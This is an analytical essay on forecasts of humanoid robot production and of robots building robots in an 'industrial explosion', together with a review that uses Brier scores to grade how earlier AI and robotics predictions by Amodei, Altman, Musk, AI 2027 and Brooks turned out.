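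Most humanoid robots now come from China, but estimates of total shipments vary. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's total at more than 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

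Some of the disagreement comes from whether people count robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold. These figures differ by less than 10%, too little to explain a twofold gap. People probably also disagree about which robots count as humanoids, since some are child-sized or roll on wheels. The independent firms' totals seem safer to use.

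The other large maker, AgiBot, has more than 300 robots performing and guiding visitors at a theme park in southern China. Another 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA stores. A store may well want to pay for these robots, but attracting attention is a large part of their job. AgiBot's factory work is closer to what Altman had in mind. The company says that its wheeled G2 robot independently checks finished tablets at the speed of the production line at a plant in Nanchang.

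UBTECH, a Chinese competitor, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Its robots have moved, sorted and assembled parts, but on trial production lines. None of these figures show how often people intervened, so a factory humanoid is much harder to judge than a Waymo.

### Five kinds of robot, five growth rates

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

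| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

They also give an average doubling time of about three years, which is easy to misuse. It is close to the simple average of the five figures in the table (38 months), more than half of which comes from robotic arms, the oldest of the five products, and it doesn't describe the growth of any actual type of robot. Applying it to humanoids assumes that a new product will grow almost as slowly as established ones.

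The humanoid rate probably overstates future growth, because it is easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and demand for humanoids for research and publicity can run out. Denain and Rivière therefore call the six-month figure anomalous. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because companies buy those for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also brought prices for four-legged robots more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, to about $1,600 for the simplest models.

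Still, the humanoid trend continued after their data ended. Starting from a 2025 total of 16,000, output that doubles every six months would reach about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while output that doubles every year would reach about 13,000. The three independent counts for that half range from 19,100 to just under 25,000.

### When the millionth humanoid would exist

Altman's essay supposes that people build the first million humanoids and that robots take over much of the work afterwards. A simple formula gives the date of the millionth robot. If output was 16,000 in 2025 and grows by a factor g each year, the total made N years after the start of 2025 is

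16,000 × (g^N − 1) / (g − 1)

Doubling every six months means that g is 4. The total then reaches a million when 4^N is about 188, which gives N = 3.8, or autumn 2028. The same calculation gives these dates for other growth rates:

| Yearly output of humanoids | Growth per year (g) | Millionth humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three years | 1.26 | Spring 2037 |
| Doubles every year | 2 | End of 2030 |
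| Doubles every six months | 4 | Autumn 2028 |
| Doubles every six months, then stays at 500,000 a year | 4, then 1 | Spring 2029 |

The first three dates are about 11 years, five years and just under three years after the end of 2025. They differ almost entirely because of the growth rate. Starting from 17,000 instead of 16,000 would move even the latest date only about three months earlier.

IDC forecasts shipments of just over 750,000 humanoids by 2030, so it apparently expects growth to slow. If that is a yearly figure and shipments grow steadily from about 60,000 this year, the millionth humanoid would ship in the first half of 2030.

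These dates are for robots built, whatever they can do. A million humanoids that greet shoppers would not start the process Altman describes.

### Gears that could limit production

The last row of the table assumes a fixed limit on production because of a part called a reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force. Robots need reducers because an electric motor spins fast with little turning force, while a joint such as the knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute with almost 100 times the turning force. The reducers must be high-precision because any looseness in the gears makes the hand or foot miss its target.

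A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of several types. The design that Denain and Rivière examined uses six planetary reducers, in joints that carry weight, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often in the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the 2025 output. The limit is lower at present because other machines need reducers too.

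Other parts are much less of a problem. There are enough torque sensors for at least 1.25 million humanoids a year and enough motors for 4.5 million, and cameras and batteries are no obstacle. But better hands could make the shortage of reducers worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies chose similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

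Reducers are hard to make well, but not as hard as computer chips, because factories work to tolerances of micrometers instead of nanometers and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. So the shortage is unlikely to delay the first million humanoids much. Even if reducer output never grew, the millionth would arrive only about half a year later, though the next ten million would be delayed much more.

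### If every employer suddenly wanted one

A robot that could do most manual jobs would create far more demand than the current trend reflects. To estimate how quickly factories could respond, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden increases in demand for other complicated products. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War drove up demand, and 2.8-fold a year during the war. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with government funding. In comparable cases, the increase in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

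The time needed to build new factories limits growth at first. In China, companies can build one in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries it takes over two years, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require roughly 110 million square feet of factory space, about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take some 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. This is possible, since the car industry is already much larger.

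Denain and Rivière expect current trends to bring production of humanoid robots to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If demand surged then, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

These estimates assume that people manage the expansion and do the building. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that make other robots, which would matter only once many capable robots were at work.

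### Robots that build robots

Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects physical work to speed up in three stages after AI has taken over most mental work. It presents this forecast in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note.

In the earliest stage, AI directs human workers. A mechanic might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI watches the engine and explains what to do next. The AI would also reorganize the factory around the mechanic. Forethought guesses that better individual work would double output, better management would triple it, and former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these would multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

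The management figure comes from evidence that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Some of that difference may come from better machines or products, which an AI giving instructions couldn't copy at once. A tenfold gain therefore looks optimistic, but this stage has the advantage of speed because it doesn't require new robots.

The next stage is fully autonomous factories, in which AI-controlled machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A group of factories, mines and power plants would together produce everything needed for a second group, rather than any single robot copying itself. Forethought estimates in two ways how long this doubling would take.

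One estimate of how fast manufacturing could grow compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all that added value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). Forethought thinks much better management could cut this to a year or less.

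Forethought's other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building their factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimated doubling time to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

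The main text of the note gives a doubling time of about a year. Its appendix concludes with "a few years", which may be the better summary because the arithmetic is rough. Either would be a large change, since the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Forethought also expects the doublings to get faster as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Suppose the cost of a robot halves with every three doublings in the number of robots, and each halving of cost also halves the doubling time. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, there would be about 262,000 times as many robots, and the doubling time would be less than a week.

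No real industry could follow that curve to the end, but it explains why Forethought thinks growth could become so fast. In Forethought's final stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines would assemble things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines might eventually double in days or weeks too. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast.

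Fruit flies show that copying this fast is physically possible, at least for something that only makes copies of itself. We can learn very little from them about how to design a machine that copies itself as fast and can also build a power plant.

### The input-output calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, Binder (2026) calculates the speed of the middle stage using more detailed data. The data come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining needed to make it. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a few percent.

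An invented economy with only robots and steel shows how the calculation works. In a year, one robot can make four tonnes of steel or assemble two new robots, each using two tonnes of steel. Some robots have to make steel while others do assembly, because assembly uses up steel and making steel adds no robots. With 100 robots, the best division is half and half. In a year, 50 robots make 200 tonnes of steel and the other 50 use it to assemble 100 new robots, which doubles the total.

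If the owners set half of the new robots to cooking and cleaning for them, the number of robots left for other work grows from 100 to 150 in a year and doubles in about 20 months instead of 12.

Real economies have far more industries, but the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of production that lets them all grow together as fast as possible. Binder applies von Neumann's method to the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, along with separate tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Robots and computer chips replace the workers. In this calculation, physical output doubles roughly every year. If half of output goes to human needs, the doubling time is 20 months, as in the invented example.

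Today's economy grows much more slowly than one with robot workers would, because it consumes about four-fifths of its output. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them. Robots remove that limit, so owners can reinvest most of the output. Robots and chips make up so little of the total cost that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate.

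The two estimates of about a year are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and others with suggesting its comparison of factories' value and output. Both estimates are for an economy that is already fully automated. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, total production takes several years to double. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière estimate. The two may be compatible, since Denain and Rivière count only humanoids.

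### What might slow the doubling

Binder's model depends on AI that can do physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would already have the skills to run a robot. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so in this view the missing part is a good controller, not better hardware. Brooks disagrees about the hardware and expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

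Binder replies to this kind of doubt that people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld, and that a factory designed for machines would need less dexterity. For example, a tool can bolt straight onto an arm instead of having a handle. This argument is convincing for new factories, which are what the growth calculation needs, but less so for repairing old buildings or for housework. GPT-6 Astra's failures with real plugs and bottles also make it doubtful that skill at desk work carries over to physical work as directly as Binder assumes.

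Some tasks might take longer to automate than others. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of labor. The shortage would begin much sooner if the remaining tasks included work that is hard to learn, such as that of experienced electricians.

Construction delays lengthen the time an economy takes to double. Suppose an economy would double every year if new factories opened the moment someone paid for them. If factories take two years to build instead, those opening today are the ones the economy could afford two years ago. If it was half as large then, it is now adding capacity at half the rate it would without the delay, so it doubles every two years. A nine-month delay, about the best that China can manage, gives a doubling time of about 17 months.

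This agrees with Binder's reply that the economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays. Forethought answers that early growth could rely on converting existing factories. Denain and Rivière point out that car plants are good candidates, but the number of these plants is limited.

The time needed to develop mines is a stronger objection to fast robot growth than the cost of minerals. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so ore could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much, and the ground holds enough for a far larger economy. But a new mine can take more than a decade to develop, and a robot economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in that time.

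Energy is the tighter limit in the early years. In Binder's transition model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas could last much longer. If people chose not to burn them because of the climate, the economy would double closer to every two years than every year, assuming today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

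Forethought instead calculates the final limit on the number of robots. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion of them, or more than 10,000 for every person alive. People would stop wanting more robots long before then, if only because of where the solar panels would have to go.

Governments can slow the spread of robots without banning them, as with the cap on Zoox's shuttles. Minneapolis is considering a rule that would require a paid human monitor in every driverless car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring...*). Such a rule would remove the main saving from having no driver.

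Binder replies that robots would go wherever the law allows them. If one state bans them, factories will open in a neighboring one, and countries that ban them will fall behind countries that allow them. That seems right for factories, which can sell their goods in places that ban the robots they use. But taxis, nurses and builders have to work where their customers are, so a local rule can keep robots out of those jobs for years.

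Binder also accepts that businesses would take time to adopt robots, but calls a few years' delay a rounding error when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating the long-run size of the economy, but a few years' delay could make Altman's dates wrong.

Demand could also run short. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth takes a little more than three doublings, or less than four years at full speed. After that, growth would depend on new wants, such as custom-built mansions, or on countries and companies that keep building to avoid falling behind. Binder expects such competition, including in weapons.

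Even a very capable planner might struggle to learn what people want. A reader of Davidson and MacAskill's discussion argues that an AI could work out how much wood and effort a chair takes, but would find it much harder to tell how much a particular person wants one. Prices now provide some of that information. Waymo already faces a small version of this problem. It drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard's first suggested explanation is that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

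## How such forecasts are scored, and how earlier ones fared

Altman's forecast about robots comes due at the end of 2027. Unless people agree beforehand on what would count, his supporters will point to the best robot of that year and his critics to everything it can't do. A fair score requires a probability and a resolution rule, set in advance, for what evidence would settle the question, but his essay gives neither. Several other forecasts about AI and robots have already come due, and some of the predicted events were late by months and others by many years.

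### A rule for each reading

Rules for scoring forecasts about robots have to specify more than rules for forecasts about software. A program's tests usually define what it should do. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper about coding agents that write robot programs, points out that an instruction to open a drawer doesn't say how far. Testers also have to decide how many attempts to make, since results vary, and who closes the drawer after each one. They should check the result themselves because, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes, a robot can carry out a grasp exactly as commanded and still miss the object.

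These rules would settle Altman's sentence under each of its three readings:

| Reading | What must happen by December 31, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated | In a room it has never seen, a robot completes at least five of ten handling tasks that outsiders choose on the day, with no teleoperation. The outsiders film every attempt. |
| Dependable | Robots of one model attempt 1,000 such tasks in at least 20 unfamiliar homes or workplaces, and complete at least 990 without human help. |
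| In wide use | At least 100,000 general-purpose robots spend most of each working day handling objects for paying customers, and each needs human help less than once a day on average. |

Other people might choose different numbers, but anyone could check whether a robot had met these. The second rule requires 1,000 attempts because an unreliable robot can pass a short test by luck. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 attempts without failing. With 1,000 attempts, even a robot that succeeds 98% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing. The third rule is lenient, since 100,000 robots would be very few compared with more than three billion human workers.

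### "Likely" and "may" as numbers

People attach very different probabilities to words like "likely". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, gave the classic example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. His essay proposed fixed ranges for such words.

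Some organizations now define their terms, such as the UN's climate panel, which uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. "May" is harder to convert to a number, because Kent grouped it with "possible", which he thought shouldn't stand for any particular odds. Suppose Altman's "will likely" means 70% and his "may" means 40%.

The most common way to score such numbers is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

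Score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says 40% scores 0.24 on average (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16). One who says 90% to sound confident averages 0.49, a worse score.

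AI did find novel insights in 2026, so at 70%, Altman's forecast for that year scores 0.09. His robot forecast can't be scored yet, but its score will depend heavily on which rule is used to judge it. If a robot passes the first rule and none passes the second, a 40% forecast scores 0.36 on the first and 0.16 on the second. A forecaster who gave 90% to the first rule and 10% to the second would score 0.01 on both. Robot forecasters should therefore give each rule its own probability.

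One score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasts of AGI have no track record to judge, since AGI had not yet arrived. People who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. A forecast in stages has an advantage because its early steps can be scored before the later ones are due.

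### Why a sequence is less likely than its steps

The chance that all three of Altman's steps happen on time is a product:

P(all three) = P(agents) × P(insights | agents) × P(robots | agents and insights)

The vertical bar means "given that". Agents had already arrived when Altman wrote, at least in the weakest sense, so the first number is about 1. Multiplying the 70% for insights by the 40% for robots, to get 28%, is correct only if the arrival of insights makes robots neither more nor less likely.

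Suppose instead that AI research speeds up robotics, so the chance of robots is 50% if AI makes discoveries in 2026 and 17% if it doesn't. The overall chance of robots is still about 40% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.17), but the chance of the whole sequence is now 35%.

The difference matters more now that AI has made discoveries. The chance of robots in 2027 has risen from 40% to 50% under the second set of numbers but hasn't changed under the first. People who agreed on every number in June 2025 could therefore disagree today because they had different views about what causes what.

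This multiplication affects long scenarios most. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. It can be the best guess at every step and still probably be wrong somewhere, so it often makes more sense to measure how fast events are moving through a scenario than to ask whether all of it came true.

### When a trend can be carried to another field

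Forecasters who lack good data on robots often extrapolate from a trend in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the best test of how reliable that is. METR estimated time horizons using nine existing benchmarks and data on driving. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months.

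The horizons for using ordinary computer programs grew about as fast but were around 50 times shorter. With a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap is about two years of progress. So the growth rate for one kind of task may hold for another even when the current level doesn't. In 2025, for example, AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, but it failed more than half of a set of simple computer tasks that typically take people under two minutes, according to Epoch AI.

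Time horizons grew more slowly in driving than elsewhere, with Tesla's doubling only about every 20 months by METR's estimate. METR used reports of how far Teslas drove between disengagements, when the driver takes over from the self-driving software, and converted the distances into minutes. If the software needs a takeover every k minutes on average, at a constant rate, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). The time horizon is the value of t at which that chance is one half, which is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers has a time horizon of about 69 minutes.

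The driving data are weak. Tesla owners may mostly turn on the driving software where they know it works, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. Still, driving was the only physical activity for which METR reported a trend, and the choice between the two rates changes a forecast a lot. If a household robot needs to work ten times as long between failures as it does now, that is 3.3 doublings. They would take a year at the newest rate for software tasks, 3.6 months per doubling, and five and a half years at Tesla's rate.

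A time horizon also makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR found that this condition fails for questions about videos. One model correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those results gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly shows that a video's length is a poor guide to how hard the questions are.

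The same problem probably affects robots. Fithian suggests that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty in robotics. For example, none of the nine frontier models Leet and colleagues tested managed to stand two bottles upright, which takes a person seconds. METR had scores for 18 simulated robot tasks, but it still needed results on individual tasks to check whether the longer ones were harder.

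METR expected that even fields with time horizons of only seconds or minutes might reach days to weeks within five years. But it also warned that benchmarks favor tasks that are cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to train on. Physical tasks are expensive to run, partly because someone has to reset the room. METR's current page on time horizons still cites the 2025 comparison and has no newer figure for driving, although progress in software has sped up since then. The 2026 robot scores cover too few months to show which rate robots will follow.

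### Amodei's 90% of the code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of all code produced, and on that reading it clearly failed. After the six months ended, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that businesses were using more AI-generated code but that the industry was nowhere near 90%. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many software companies still gave much lower figures than the leading AI labs. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code companies put into use, though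 a chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), the AI safety research group Redwood Research tested a more charitable reading, that Amodei meant only his own company. It first decided to count mainly code that goes into shared projects, excluding short scripts that somebody runs once. On that basis, it estimated that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's code in October 2025, seven months after the forecast. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

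By then Amodei had said in an interview that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he narrowed this to "many teams". This troubled Redwood more than the missed date did.

To score Amodei's forecast, Redwood took "three to six months" to mean an even chance by about four and a half months, and so about a 65% chance by six. The prediction had not come true by then, which gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Redwood's own score is in bits, and one forecaster beats another by one bit if they gave twice as much probability to what actually happened. Amodei had in effect given 35% to "not yet", so a skeptic who gave it 70% would have beaten him by one bit.

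The charitable version of the forecast came true later. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the company's claim in January, ten months after the forecast. But Anthropic's reported figure was 80% in June 2026 and over 90% in its October securities filing, which covered September, so the January claim was probably based on a narrower measure. Depending on the measure, Anthropic reached 90% ten to eighteen months after Amodei's forecast, which was four to twelve months after his deadline. Redwood had guessed it would take nine to fifteen months from the forecast.

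At the same event, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years, AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work that people do. Taken as 75%, that forecast will score 0.06 if it comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast covering a decade, but it is two to four times the six months he had allowed in his forecast about code.

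### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail to meet these goals.

OpenAI announced the intern in September 2026, exactly on time. If "intern" means a system that sometimes completes a few days of research work, OpenAI met its goal. But its agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. A human intern who failed that often would need a lot of supervision, as many interns do.

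OpenAI set the goal, built the intern and judged it good enough, without having published a test in advance. The announcement may still be true, but it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's ability to forecast. The 2028 goal has the same weakness unless OpenAI says beforehand what its automated researcher must be able to do.

### Musk's cars and robots

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made more forecasts about robots with specific dates than almost anyone. In his best-known forecast, from April 2019, he said Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The table lists this forecast with later targets. The 2025 results for the robotaxis come from Brooks, and the results for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, come from Musk's remarks on the company's earnings calls.

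| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million robotaxis (April 2019) | 2020 | None. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| 500 robotaxis in Austin (October 2025) | End of 2025 | In November, Musk lowered the target to doubling the fleet, which meant about 60 |
| Robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston | End of 2025 | None. Tesla's rides around San Francisco had a human driver |
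| Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful work (January 2025) | End of 2025 | In January 2026, Musk said Tesla's factories weren't yet using Optimus in any material way |

Slow manufacturing can't explain the first miss, because Musk expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis. If the software had been dependable, Tesla could have had a huge fleet almost immediately. Tesla says its cars had driven a million miles without a supervisor aboard by September 2026, so the capability did arrive, at least on a small scale, about six years late.

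Other companies made similar mistakes. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, on time or late. He doesn't count a car as fully self-driving if it can get advice from a remote worker. A more lenient judge would probably say that Waymo had fulfilled some of the forecasts late.

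### *AI 2027* at two-thirds speed

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score because it contains many numbers. In February 2026 its authors compared these numbers with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, events that the scenario places a year ahead take about 18 months. Most of the predictions without numbers, such as that agents would be impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

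The 65% is an average across categories, which the group preferred because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%.

The individual results also varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace its model actually implied.

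At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, it thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027.

Some of the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 can already be checked. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9-fold by then. In February, the group judged this measure to be behind schedule. The group's November estimate for Anthropic was 1.7-fold, which is close, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

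Time horizons, by contrast, seem to be behind the scenario. In a model that matches the scenario's speed, AI could complete tasks that take people about three working weeks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's newest figure is about one week at a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still an eighth of that, it is about five hours, or one twenty-fourth of the model's figure. Closing that gap would take about 16 months even at the current fast rate. So progress looks nearly on schedule by one measure and more than a year behind by another, a difference that a single grade for the scenario's speed hides.

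### Brooks's list

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and that others would happen "by" a certain year or not in his lifetime. He reports that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

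He was right that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. He expected talking assistants that could remember long conversations and avoid repeating themselves to be on sale by 2025, and now calls that too optimistic. He made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9, but was surprised by how quickly its flights increased, from a total of 46 when he made his list to 582 eight years later. The rocket's record shows that complicated machines can spread quickly once they work dependably.

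Brooks (2026) revised the list mid-year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He judged seven predictions before their deadlines and left 19 open. One of the seven was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. He said nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of these repeatedly. Another was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028.

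For the taxis, he relaxed his definition to include services like Waymo's, in which remote workers can help. That makes the prediction harder to get right, though he will probably still be right. His reasoning is already slightly out of date, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it couldn't multiply that by five in a year, but it had reached 14 by the autumn.

Brooks didn't extend this change to his prediction that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he doesn't count it because people help the cars and the cars choose some of the stopping points. If he allowed remote help here too, the prediction would hold only because of the stopping points. This is probably his most serious miss, because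 a passenger would say that the service he had ruled out before 2032 had already arrived. By Brooks's own count, it came eight years earlier than he had predicted.

"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than "by" predictions. Brooks said electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so he was right, but he would have been equally right with 2035 or 2050. Somebody who predicted in 2018 that nothing on Brooks's list would ever happen would also have a good record so far. If Brooks had given a probability for each year, readers could have seen how much he knew.

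### Why robots look later than everything else

In these cases, forecasts of what AI can do at a computer were off by months, or perhaps a year or two, with some too early and others too late. Amodei's forecast about code was too early. But in August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast put the chance of the research speedup that the project reported in November at less than 4%, and Altman hadn't expected AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem so soon.

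Errors in forecasts about adoption were less consistent. The industry as a whole has still not reached the 90% that Amodei forecast, and Altman admits that everyone's timetables for economic change were too aggressive. Revenue, however, grew faster than people expected. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to an AI Digest survey on AI progress during 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyze, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The actual score was 81%, but they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

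Forecasts about robots had the largest errors, nearly always because robots progressed more slowly than predicted. The delay was usually in making them dependable rather than in first demonstrating a task. Holson, who set robots a series of household challenges, was surprised by how soon they could do almost all of them. Musk's Tesla cars could drive themselves some of the time long before the company could safely operate them without human supervision.

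Famous cases make this pattern look stronger than it is, because people remember forecasts that sounded extreme. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's forecast about code, which its writer had put in his calendar in 2025, expecting to laugh at it a year later. He decided instead that Amodei had been only partly wrong. Forecasts that sound sensible get less attention. Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did, then promised five more cities for 2026 and did better than that. Hardly anyone cites those forecasts, though they were also about robots.

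The remedy is to score a complete list of forecasts. State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, has published 78 predictions since 2018 and publicly graded 69 of them. Its authors say their worst recent miss was predicting that investment in humanoid robots would fade if the robots didn't find a real market. They underestimated how much money a good story can attract. But even a complete list includes only what its authors chose to predict. In 2018, Brooks nearly forecast that Bitcoin would collapse to $200. He wisely left it out because he knew little about the subject, and the omission also made his record look better.

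### What company leaders know and what they want

Unlike outsiders, the heads of AI companies know how their unreleased models perform, how much computing power they have ordered and what their researchers plan to try next. That should make them better than most people at forecasting what their own models will do in the coming months. It helps them much less in forecasting how quickly other businesses will change or whether a robot's hand will last a year.

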